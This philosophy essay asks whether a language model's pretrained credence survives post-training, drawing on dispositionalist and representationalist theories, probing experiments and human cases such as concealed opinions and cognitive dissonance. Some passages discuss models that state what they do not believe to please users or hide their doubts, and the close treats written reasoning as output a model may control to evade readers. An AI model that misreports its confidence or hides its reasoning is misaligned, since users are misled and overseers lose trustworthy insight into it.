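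Jerry Fodor thought that mental representations are sentences in a *language of thought*, an inner code that all humans share. Similarly, when someone types 4 into cell A1 of a spreadsheet, the program produces an expression in machine code which means that A1 contains 4. If column B must always be twice column A, the program then produces another expression which means that B1 contains 8. Fodor thought a person believes p if they have an inner sentence that means p and plays a "belief-like" role. The mind must be able to call it up when drawing relevant conclusions and when working out how to get what the person wants. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in the "belief box", whereas the same sentence in the "desire box" would be a wish that p were true.

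Fred Dretske based his account on biological function. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point downwards, so bacteria that follow them swim away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. The magnets' function is therefore to indicate where the safe water is. In general, an organism represents p if it has a part whose function is to enter a certain state only when p holds, and the part is now in that state. Bacteria don't have beliefs on this account. A believer needs many such parts, which must work together, come partly from learning and be ready to guide behaviour. Dretske thought exactly how rich this system must be was only a matter of terminology.

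Dretske's account has the odd consequence that post-training could change what a state represents without changing its value. Suppose pretraining gave a state in the network the function of tracking how many arches the bridge had. Reward training might then give the same state the function of tracking which answer human raters prefer. The state could stay at 0.70 throughout, but it would no longer be a credence about arches.

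Philosophers also disagree about the format of representations, which affects how far a change spreads. If a mind stores sentences, changing "the bridge had five arches" to "the bridge had six arches" leaves a separate sentence saying the number was odd unchanged. If it stores something like a map or a drawing, adding an arch changes both the number and whether it is odd. The sentence view would more easily explain a post-trained model that said the bridge had six arches but still called the number odd, though neural networks may use neither format.

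### Typical causes and typical effects

*Functionalists*, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, compare them to devices like hard drives. A hard drive can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it interacts with the computer in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that philosophers often treat as characteristic of belief:

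- **Inference.** Thinking about propositions that one believes, and that clearly imply p, typically causes belief in p.
- **Perception.** Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red.
- **Action.** Believing that an act would bring about some result, and wanting that result, typically causes an intention to act.
- **Assertion.** Believing p typically leads to asserting p, in conditions that favour sincerity.

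Perception and inference are *backward-looking* relations, which concern what produces a belief, while action and assertion are *forward-looking* relations, which concern what a belief produces. We can see dispositionalists as functionalists who define belief using only the forward-looking relations. They can agree that looking at red shirts causes beliefs about red shirts, but they don't treat this as part of what a belief is. This description doesn't fit every dispositionalist; Ryle, for example, did not think that a disposition causes the behaviour that displays it.

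A belief's typical causes matter when two post-trained models behave alike. Suppose both behave exactly as if their credence in p were 0.89, but one was fine-tuned on new surveyors' reports and the other was rewarded for sounding firm. A dispositionalist would attribute the same credence to both. A functionalist who counts typical causes as part of a belief's functional role might doubt that the second model has a credence of 0.89.

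The word "typically" limits this doubt. A belief formed through wishful thinking is still a belief because it is the kind of state that evidence usually produces and changes. Likewise, the second model's 0.89 can be a credence if evidence about bridges normally moves the state that carries it. If only rewards and the tone of the conversation move that state, it is more like a setting for how firmly the model speaks.

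Functionalism and representationalism are compatible if a belief is a representation that plays a particular functional role. But there is some tension between them, because on Dretske's account what a state represents depends partly on its history, and two states with the same current causes and effects could have different histories. One solution is to count history as part of what "typically" causes a state. Another is to say that a state's present role alone determines what it represents. Hofweber and colleagues' argument that pretrained models have no beliefs depends on some version of the historical view, so a functionalist who considers only the present role can reject it.

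### Storage, access and fragments

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version of this combined view called *psychofunctionalism*. They define belief by its role in the laws that cognitive science discovers, not by its role in common sense. According to these laws, for example, people tend to avoid information that reflects badly on what they believe, and feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict. In the "sleeper effect", people reject a claim because they distrust its source, but find it more credible later as they forget where it came from. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositionalists have difficulty explaining this effect, since it is unclear why a disposition would grow stronger without being exercised.

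These laws come from experiments on people. If a state must obey them to be a belief, a network that revises its estimates without discomfort might have no beliefs, in which case it never had the 0.70 credence. A psychofunctionalist could look instead for laws that govern the network's own states, but would then need to explain why they are laws of belief. Common-sense functionalism avoids this problem because its list of causes and effects includes nothing peculiar to human psychology.

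Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that minds literally store beliefs, in the same sense that computers store data. They distinguish storage from *access*, the ability to retrieve what is stored. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a man reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, drives towards it anyway and remembers the email only as he approaches. Schwitzgebel treats this as in-between believing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the man had the belief all along but failed to access it in time. Access comes in degrees, because stored items vary in how many mental systems can retrieve them, how easily, under how wide a range of conditions, and with how much effect on behaviour.

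They also think that people store their beliefs in separate *fragments*, which can contradict one another. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Storing these beliefs in different fragments would explain how the contradiction lasted and why different beliefs guided him at different times. Some dispositionalists also say that beliefs are fragmented, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that, without stored items, this restates the inconsistency without explaining it.

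Fragmentation allows a verdict that combines two of the earlier five. A post-trained model might store one credence of 0.70 for planning and another of 0.89 for conversation. It would still use the old credence in one of these settings, so that credence would be neither masked nor replaced, and the model would have no single credence overall.

Unlike a database, a network does not store each fact at a separate address. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations are in its parameters, and that the activations a prompt produces correspond to what a person currently has in mind.

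### Whether dispositions explain behaviour

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument for stored representations is that a disposition doesn't cause behavior until something triggers it. A glass's fragility doesn't break it until something hits it. Likewise, a disposition to fetch a beer doesn't get anyone off the couch until a mental event triggers it, and they think that event is the activation of a representation.

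A dispositionalist can answer that the physical or psychological basis of the disposition is the cause. Representationalists reply with a dilemma. If the basis is neural, each belief corresponds to a huge list of possible brain states with nothing useful in common, which makes it hard to see how beliefs could produce behaviour so predictably. If the basis is psychological, the obvious candidates are representations, which makes the explanation representationalist. A dispositionalist also can't easily deny that beliefs cause anything. When someone believes p, believes that p implies q and so comes to believe q, the first two beliefs seem to cause the third. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, includes drawing conclusions among the dispositions that make up a belief.

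Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's clearest example is an experiment on sorting cards. People asked to make a pile of the spades and clubs are faster and more accurate than people asked to make a pile of the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions describe the same cards. They explain that someone with the second instruction has a more complex representation of the task, which contains negations, and must do extra work to match each card to it. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but that only describes the result without explaining it.

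This is good evidence that structured representations explain some behaviour, but weaker evidence that beliefs are those representations. Schwitzgebel accepts that representations may produce a believer's dispositions, but he identifies the belief with the pattern of dispositions. The disagreement is therefore about whether the definition of belief should follow the best explanation of behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that it should, because science is our best guide to what exists.

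### Testing whether a credence persists

On the combined view, the credence of 0.70 survives post-training if the network still has a state that represents p to degree 0.70, and if enough of that state's role survives too. Suppose a researcher finds a value of 0.70 for p inside the post-trained model, which gives 0.89 when a user asks. The value could be any of these:

- **Unspoken.** The model's inferences, bets and plans depend on the 0.70, but its direct answers don't.
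- **Unused.** An outside observer can read the 0.70 from the activations, but changing it has no effect on anything the model does.
- **Rarely used.** The 0.70 guides everything the model does when the question comes inside a surveyor's report, and nothing otherwise.

A credence of 0.70 that the model no longer states has lost only its connection with assertion. Functionalists link belief to assertion only in conditions that favour sincerity, and post-training may have removed those conditions by rewarding firm answers. The natural verdict is that the credence was "kept but masked". A dispositionalist would usually agree, because most of the model's dispositions still fit 0.70. A conversation could complicate the case, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. After writing a firm "Yes", the model may reason from it, and for the rest of that conversation its inferences,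 like its assertions, would fit 0.89.

If a model's activations encode a credence of 0.70 that the model never uses, they contain information but the model does not hold a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the difference with Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a sufficiently powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it, in which case the model need not have represented the board. The researchers therefore edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Editing an unused 0.70 in the same way would not change the model's output.

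Kai's knowledge of snails also had no effect for several days, but Kai could use it when the subject came up, whereas the model would not use an unused 0.70 in any circumstances. Representationalists can therefore conclude that the old credence is gone, even though its value can still be read. If another state now carries 0.89 and plays the full role, the old credence has been "replaced". If no state plays that role, it has been "destroyed".

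Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum write of stored representations as things that a person literally believes, but a store of beliefs is presumably something that inference and planning can draw on. Their view therefore need not imply that an unused 0.70 is a belief that the model can no longer access. If storage alone were enough, a network would believe anything its parameters happened to record.

A state can also affect behaviour without being a credence of 0.70, as in the model whose later layer always raises an early value of 0.70 to 0.89. Editing the early value would change what the model does. But a model with a credence of 0.70 should pay to check the archive before it orders materials, and this model orders at once, as everything else it does also fits 0.89. The early value is closer to a first impression that someone corrects before acting. To count as a credence of 0.70, a state must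 affect behaviour in the way a credence of 0.70 would. A representationalist who applies this requirement will agree with the dispositionalist that the model's credence is 0.89.

The two views are more likely to disagree when the model rarely uses the 0.70. A dispositionalist who counts how often the old response appears may treat the few surveyor's reports that elicit it as an Achilles' heel and say that the credence is gone. A representationalist can say that the model still stores the credence but most prompts fail to reach it, just as the driver still had his belief about the closed bridge. However, a surveyor's report might instead lead the model to imitate a cautious writer and work out a lower figure from scratch, without retrieving anything. Such caution would lower its confidence in many propositions in much the same way, whereas retrieval would restore each proposition's own earlier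 value.

### How a state could carry a degree

Schwitzgebel argues that representationalism makes belief too all-or-nothing, since a representation is either in the mind or not, but people often half-believe things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that an item can be fully stored but only partly accessible. That may explain in-between believing, but it doesn't explain credences, because confidence and accessibility can vary separately. The driver in the example had no doubt that the bridge was closed, but remembered it too late. A gambler can have a credence of 0.50 in heads that comes to mind at once. A degree of belief therefore has to be in the stored state or in how the mind combines several states. This could work in at least three ways, and post-training would affect each differently.

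The network might represent its credence in p by the strength of an activation pattern, with the strength equal to the log-odds of p. A strength of 0.85 would then mean a credence of 0.70. Suppose post-training makes some later layer multiply all such values by about 2.5. The log-odds of p become about 2.1, which is a probability of 0.89. A credence of 0.60 in another proposition would become about 0.73, while one of 0.50 would stay the same. Lowering the temperature to about 0.41 would have the same effect. Whether the original credence survives depends on where the multiplication happens. If it happens only on the way to a spoken answer, plans and inferences can still use the original 0.85, so the model keeps its credence of 0.70 but doesn't state it. If it happens before anything uses the value, the model acts in every way like one with a credence of 0.89.

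The network might store a credence as an explicit probability, such as the claim "the probability that the bridge had five arches is 0.70". This solves the yes-or-no problem, since the model either stores the claim or doesn't, and the number is part of the claim's content. But a belief about a probability differs from a degree of belief. A model could store the fact that historians are 70% sure, and repeat it accurately, while betting and planning in ways that fit a different figure. It could also be more or less confident in the claim itself, and that confidence would need its own encoding.

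A credence might also depend on many stored states. The network might keep traces of ten accounts of the bridge, seven of which mention five arches, and weigh them up when someone asks. No stored state would then have the value 0.70. If post-training left every trace intact but gave more weight to the majority, the result could rise to 0.89. The model would keep the grounds for its old credence but lose the credence itself. A developer could recover 0.70 by restoring the old weighting, but this would not show that the model had believed p to that degree in the meantime.

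Experiments provide evidence that networks can encode degrees of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer can't see which state the process is in, but can assign each state a probability. These probabilities add up to one, so with three hidden states, every possible set of them corresponds to a point in a triangle. The networks' activations formed the same geometric arrangement as the ideal observer's probabilities, even when the arrangement was a fractal. The activations also contained information about the sequence beyond the next token.

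Goldstein and Levinstein say that this information amounts to the network's credences about the hidden state. If so, the network encodes a probability distribution over several alternatives, not a separate strength for each sentence. This answers the general objection that an internal representation could not represent a degree of belief, though it does not show how a large language model encodes a credence about a medieval bridge.

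### Which representation did the work

Schwitzgebel's other objections concern the number of things that people believe. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he targets "industrial-strength" representationalism in the style of Fodor and Mandelbaum. One of its four theses, Presence, is that in standard cases someone who believes p has a representation with the content p. He thinks that such a view also requires a definite answer about which representations caused a given action, and he calls the resulting difficulty the *Problem of Causal Specification*.

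Schwitzgebel gives the example of Cynthia, who gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She might have retrieved the representation "there's beer in the fridge", "there's beer in the refrigerator door", "there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge" or "there's probably beer where my roommate usually puts it". If such descriptions can vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion candidates, and Cynthia seems to believe all of them. Schwitzgebel finds it absurd to suppose that exactly one of these, or exactly 37, caused her to get up. He compares looking for the representation responsible to looking for the one sentence that states the cause of the First World War.

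Representationalists can answer that Cynthia has one detailed representation, like a labelled map of the kitchen, and that the billion sentences are all partial descriptions of it. Schwitzgebel objects that this gives up Presence. A person who knows no geometry can picture a triangle, and it follows from that representation that the angles add up to 180 degrees, but the person doesn't believe this. Representationalists also have to explain which parts of the map Cynthia was using when she stood up, and that brings the original problem back.

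Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat the question of which beliefs a person stores as empirical. Someone who knows that there are eight planets will also agree that there are fewer than 127, but will probably take slightly longer, because retrieving a stored item is faster than inferring something from it. Reaction times could therefore show which beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that any scientifically respectable version of their view will often conflict with everyday judgements about who believes what.

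Response time would not work the same way for a language model, since the network applies the same number of layers to each token. Researchers can instead look for the layer where a piece of information first becomes readable. If "the bridge had five arches" becomes readable at an earlier layer than "the bridge had an odd number of arches", the model may be deriving the second from the first. Researchers can also edit internal states one at a time and watch what changes, which they cannot do with Cynthia. The problem of causal specification is therefore easier to investigate in networks than in people.

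The results might still favour Schwitzgebel. If hundreds of small features each moved the answer slightly, and none of them meant simply that the bridge had five arches, there would be no good way to say which one was the belief. A more modest representationalist could say that the features together represent p well enough, without an internal sentence for each belief. On that view, a researcher can still distinguish an unspoken credence of 0.70 from an unused one by editing many features at once and seeing whether the model's plans change.

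### Conditions for a language model

None of this applies to language models unless they have representations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that they do, using five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's outputs, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Evidence from Othello-GPT supports the first two. As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given correctly labelled grids with a symbol in the north or east and could then label symbols in the south or west.

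Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. They see instability as perhaps the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Modern coding agents divide a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails, which looks like action guided by beliefs and goals. But their users set the goals, each session may start with no memory of the last, and post-training may have given them a patchwork of different habits for responding to prompts.

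Goldstein and Levinstein consider the reply that a model's answers vary because it has a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe. Varying answers would then be a sign that the model has beliefs it doesn't state. Even so, they think representationalists can answer the question of whether models have beliefs more easily than interpretationists can, because researchers can examine everything inside a model but have more limited evidence about its behaviour.

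*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein had a practical reason for looking inside the model. We can often learn people's credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also wrote that models do not plan over long periods. That is less true now that coding agents exist, so behaviour is better evidence of a model's credences than it was in 2024.

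*Accuracy* means that the values decoded from the representation should be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require a good result on a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their real credence. The Brier score is one example. In a version that pays in dollars, someone who reports $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ if the proposition is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. The expected payment for someone with a credence of 0.70 is

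$$0.7\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + 0.3\left[1-x^2\right]$$

The slope of this expression is $1.4-2x$, which is zero at $x = 0.70$, so the honest report of 0.70 earns the most, 79 cents on average. Reporting 0.89 earns about 75 cents.

*Coherence* means that the decoded values should roughly obey the laws of probability and be the same for sentences with the same meaning. The method should also work for logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Accuracy and coherence together aren't enough, because other properties can satisfy both. A probe might be detecting whether most people in the West believe a claim, or whether the claim is true and easy to check online.

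*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on the sizes of numbers also works for the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this condition partly on practical grounds. A model that tracked the truth differently in each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use one method to read them. They mention weak evidence that the models of the time did not meet a strong form of the condition.

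*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer would when deciding what to output. In their example, a researcher changes a model's internal state so that it represents the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now chooses a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably using that state as a belief. For the bridge, the matching test would be to raise the internal value from 0.70 and see whether the model stops paying to check the archive. Use is the hardest condition to test in general, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but act on them differently, and researchers seldom know everything else that affects an output.

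All four conditions come in degrees, and after post-training different states can best satisfy different conditions. Suppose that, over many questions, a set of unused values is well calibrated while the values that guide the model's behaviour are overconfident. The unused values then do better on accuracy but worse on use. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want true beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. Values that the model never uses cannot explain any success, which suggests that the unused 0.70 should not count as the model's credence, even if it is the better estimate.

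Herrmann and Levinstein meant the conditions to apply to a model at a single time. People's beliefs mostly stay the same from day to day and change in fairly predictable ways when they learn something, but Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require anything similar of a model whose parameters are changing in training. A model could therefore meet all four conditions with a credence of 0.70 before post-training and meet them again with a credence of 0.89 afterwards. In their view, this lack of continuity would be no reason to deny that either was a real credence.

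## Suppressed, falsified and forgotten beliefs in people

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't show whether a model's old credence is gone or has only stopped appearing in its answers. What people say can also differ from what they believe, and we have much more practice judging people's beliefs. A frightened citizen may hide an opinion, a parent may refuse to face a fact, and anyone can gradually forget a name. Some people may come to believe what they first said only for money. Post-training could resemble any of these cases, and they support different verdicts on whether the old credence survives.

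### Opinions hidden out of fear

A Muscovite who silently condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 had to applaud speeches that praised them, though he perhaps whispered his real opinion to his wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that such a person would also be disposed to speak up if the political climate changed, though he might never have the chance.

Dispositionalists and representationalists can both classify the frightened man's belief about the purges as "kept but masked". For dispositionalists, fear excuses his silence, as stinginess excuses Joe's refusal to mention his beer, and his private dispositions still fit the belief. Representationalists can point to his stored opinion of the purges, which he uses when deciding which neighbours to trust.

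*«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (Rowbottom, 2007) describes a less sympathetic case, based on Ryle's description of believing that the ice is dangerously thin. A man tells himself that the ice is thin, skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. But he doesn't warn anyone, or object when others call the ice safe, because he would enjoy seeing someone fall through it. Rowbottom thinks that a further truth about the man's belief underlies these mixed dispositions, and that he may simply have a high credence that the ice is thin. Rowbottom accepts that Schwitzgebel's excusing conditions deal with this problem, so they agree about what the man thinks but differ over how to define belief.

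The economist Timur Kuran studied concealment on the scale of whole societies in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure, and he thought people misrepresent what they know in the same way. His theory explains how public opinion can change much faster than private opinion. Suppose ten people oppose a government, and each will protest once a certain number of others do. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first protester brings out the second, and soon all ten are in the street. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the protest never grows beyond one person, although everyone's opinion of the government is the same as in the first case. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many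 of the people who joined the crowds already held the opinions they began to express.

Kuran also thought that long concealment could change what people privately believe. If nobody voices an objection, younger people never hear it and many sincerely accept the official view, so a belief can die out in a society even if the people who hid it never gave it up.

Post-training resembles the Muscovite's case if it discourages a model from expressing doubt but leaves its plans, bets and inferences unchanged. As with Kuran's crowds, one sign of concealment would be that the model quickly returned to its old opinions, without new arguments, once the pressure ended. Suppose a user tells the model that hedged answers are welcome, and it goes back to 0.70 for the bridge and to its earlier figure for each of a hundred other propositions. The instruction contains no information about these propositions,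 so the model must have kept some information specific to each.

### Self-deception and divided belief

In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. At lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely says that Adam has no such problem. She defends him when her husband voices concern. But when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid and suspicious and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back.

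Unlike the Muscovite, whose private opinion is steady, Geraldine is as divided in her inner speech as in her conversation. Schwitzgebel challenges the view that her belief changes with her situation by asking what she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. He concludes that she is in between believing and not believing that her son smokes, and that no hidden fact would settle the question. Other philosophers have held that self-deceived people really believe the unpleasant truth, its opposite, or both.

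Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that Geraldine stores conflicting beliefs in separate fragments and uses different ones in different situations. Rowbottom prefers to describe such cases with credences. A person can consistently give p a credence of 0 on one body of background information and 1 on another, and bloodshot eyes are evidence of drug use, so seeing them could change Geraldine's credence. But a difference in information can't be the whole explanation, since she still remembers the eyes when she goes to lunch. Rowbottom also allows that credences can be unstable and change with mood alone. Such changes would be irrational, but belief would still be a matter of degree.

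Similarly, a model's credence that the bridge had five arches might depend on its prompt. If the prompt includes a surveyor's report that it did, a rise from 0.70 to 0.89 is ordinary learning. If two prompts differ only in that one is a chat and the other is a form, the model has learned nothing about arches. Rowbottom could say that the model has an unstable credence, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that it stores two credences, and Schwitzgebel that neither number describes it well.

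Geraldine has a motive for not facing the truth, and other people press her to be consistent. Her husband can remind her on Friday of what she said on Monday. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last may never encounter the conflicting answer it gave in another, so it could stay inconsistent indefinitely without avoiding any unpleasant thought.

People can say one thing and act on another without obviously deceiving themselves. Schwitzgebel discusses those who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if their own were superior. He treats them as in-between believers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that such a person stores both egalitarian beliefs, which guide conscious planning and speech, and racist beliefs, which guide less deliberate behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone of another race. Schwitzgebel asks whether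 saying that the person believes both adds anything except confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that it correctly describes something about how the mind is organised and what it stores.

These cases count against assuming that the older of two attitudes is the real one. Suppose a woman grew up with racist beliefs and later gave them up after thinking about the evidence. It would be odd to call her biased reactions her true opinion just because they are older than her egalitarian judgements. Similarly, 0.70 isn't a model's real credence just because it came first. But there may be more reason to call the woman's new view her real one than to call 0.89 the model's real credence, because she reached her view by weighing reasons and can use it to correct her reactions. If a model learned only to sound firm, its new answers might have no such connection to the evidence about the bridge.

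### A name that fades

In his first year at university, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall. He expects that by eighty he will not remember Konstantin at all. For decades in between, he will remember the name in some circumstances and not in others. Rowbottom recounts that Schwitzgebel finds it odd to suppose that the belief disappears at one particular moment.

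Schwitzgebel illustrates the stages of forgetting with the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. Soon after he left, he could recite it easily. Later, recalling it took effort and sometimes failed, and then he needed a prompt. He expected that one day he would only be able to pick it out from a list, and that eventually he would lose even that ability. His confidence doesn't decline smoothly, because he may be certain of the number with the right prompt and have no idea without it.

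Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the example leaves out the facts that would settle what he believes. Someone who recognises a name but can't recall it still has it stored and has lost only some ways of retrieving it. If they can't recognise it either, they may have lost all access to it or may no longer have it stored. Testing recall and recognition under many conditions would help tell these failures apart.

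Rowbottom separates the memory from the belief. The memory might remain intact but suddenly become impossible to retrieve, and the belief could end at that moment. He also objects that Schwitzgebel could have been too drunk to remember the name in his first year, which would seem to make even his belief at that time an in-between one. Schwitzgebel can answer that drunkenness is an excusing condition. It prevents recall for a few hours, and the rest of his dispositions return when he is sober.

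Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, goes further than Rowbottom and argues that if believing p requires a special relation to a mental representation of p, then there are no stored beliefs. This would be awkward for representationalists, who usually explain standing beliefs as stored items. Applied to a language model, it would mean that neither 0.70 nor 0.89 is a belief while the model is idle. Whether a credence persists would then depend on whether the model would form it again when the question came up.

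If a post-trained model's parameters still contain the old value but no prompt brings it back, then on Rowbottom's suggestion the model has at most a memory of its credence. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whether the credence survives depends largely on whether anything in the network could still retrieve the value. If a few prompts brought back the old pattern of response, a dispositionalist could again call this an in-between case.

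When people forget something, they usually have nothing in its place, and they often notice. If asked for Konstantin's surname, Schwitzgebel might say that he can't remember it. The post-trained model instead gives an answer, and with more confidence than before post-training. A closer human comparison is someone who learns a friend's new telephone number and can then recall the old one only when holding an old phone. The new number has replaced the old one for nearly every purpose, even if some memory of the old one remains.

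### Pretence that becomes belief

A person who pretends to have an opinion may end up with it. In the 1950s, Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when things they know about themselves don't fit together. Someone who finds a task dull but has told others that it was fun can reduce the discomfort by deciding that it was fun after all. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treat the total dissonance as a function of

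$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

where $D$ is the sum of the dissonances involving the false statement and $C$ is the sum of whatever fits with having made it, such as a payment. If $D$ is 3, raising $C$ from 1 to 9 lowers the fraction from 0.75 to 0.25. The theory therefore predicts that people who lie for a small payment will change their opinion more than those who lie for a large one.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told him, falsely, that the study compared people who expected to enjoy the tasks with people who had no expectations. In two of the three groups, the experimenter added that the assistant who usually talked to the next participant was away, and offered the student $1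 or $20 to take over and to be on call in future. The student then told a waiting woman, secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. When she replied that a friend had found them boring, most students insisted that they were interesting.

Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know the student's group asked him to rate the tasks. The students thought the interview was part of a separate review of experiments by the psychology department. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11 students, which left 20 in each group. Both ratings in the table run from −5 to +5.

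| Average rating | No lie | Lie for $1 | Lie for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

Students paid one dollar rated the tasks significantly more enjoyable than either of the other groups did. The answers about a similar experiment followed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters found the twenty-dollar students slightly more convincing, if anything. This is evidence against the possibility that the one-dollar students persuaded themselves by working harder at the lie.

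The experiment has two weaknesses. Nobody asked the students for their opinion before they lied, so any change has to be inferred from differences between the groups. The experimenters also excluded 7 of the 27 students in the one-dollar group, but only 4 of the 24 in the twenty-dollar group. Two of those excluded from the one-dollar group had told the woman that the experiment was really boring, and they would probably have given low ratings.

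Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested cognitive dissonance theory with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They based their study on an experiment from 1983 rather than the one from 1959. The 1983 experiment had only ten people in each group, but it measured attitudes both before and after participants wrote an essay against their own views. Studies of this kind remind people that they are free to refuse, instead of offering a small payment, so that they have no outside excuse for what they wrote. In the replication, people reminded of their freedom ended up with much the same attitudes as people who simply received instructions. But people who wrote against their own views did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote about something neutral. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication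 Fails*, conclude that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of this type of experiment.

The replication casts doubt on dissonance as the explanation but supports the simpler claim that arguing for a view can change a person's attitude. Festinger and Carlsmith mention earlier studies by Irving Janis and Bert King, who found that people changed their minds more after improvising a speech than after reading one aloud. Janis and King thought the speakers convinced themselves by inventing new arguments.

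Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat the 1959 result as a real change of belief. On their account, the one-dollar students believed that they were good people, had no adequate excuse for lying, and resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task was fun. A dispositionalist would want evidence beyond a rating, and the students' greater willingness to take part again is weak evidence of the right kind. If they also recommended the tasks to friends and looked forward to repeating them, the old opinion would be "replaced" on either theory.

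Training a model to give confident answers could likewise change its credence as well as its report. Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiments somewhat resemble Janis and King's, in that producing the words had less effect than working with the reasons behind them. Fine-tuning a model on answers in Darwin's or Aristotle's voice barely moved its internal signal of truth, while training on a fuller account of the character's outlook moved that signal more.

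The students knew about the money, and twenty dollars gave them a reason for the lie that had nothing to do with whether the tasks were fun. A model, however, can be trained by reinforcement learning without knowing that any reward exists. In the ideal solution with a drift penalty, doubling the reward advantage of "Yes" doubles the shift in the log-odds of "Yes". So we shouldn't expect a large reward to protect a model's old credence the way twenty dollars seemed to protect the students' opinion.

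### A motive and a private life

To hide his opinion of the purges, the Muscovite has to keep using it to decide which remarks to avoid and whom he can safely talk to. If a model deliberately understated its doubts about the bridge, it would use its old credence in a similar way. But post-training could also raise the log-odds of "Yes" directly, without giving the model a motive to hide anything and without any step that uses the 0.70. In that case, concealment couldn't explain the new answers, and the old credence would have no hidden role.

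Philosophers have imagined beings whose mental states hardly ever show in their behaviour. Hilary Putnam's "super-spartans" feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs of it. Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" have beliefs and desires about the weather but are incapable of acting on them. Schwitzgebel can accept that the weather watchers have beliefs because they have the thoughts and feelings that usually go with believing, but he says that without these there would be no reason to regard them as believers. If everything a model does fits a credence of 0.89, this comparison could support attributing a hidden credence of 0.70 to it only if the model had some equivalent of the weather watchers' thoughts and feelings.

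### Written reasoning as inner speech

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the most obvious candidate for such an inner life. Ryle accepted that people hold "silent colloquies" with themselves that nobody else could overhear. A model's written reasoning is similar in some ways, since it precedes and influences the answer and can include doubts that the answer leaves out. Suppose the model writes that the sources on the bridge are mixed, that the chance of five arches is about 70%, and that the user wants a firm reply, but then answers only "Yes". This would be good evidence that its credence was "kept but masked".

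But written reasoning is still output that developers can read and reward or penalise. It is therefore more like a diary that the Muscovite knows the police may read than like his thoughts. Models can also differ in how much they control it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's Gemini models have more control over what appears in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

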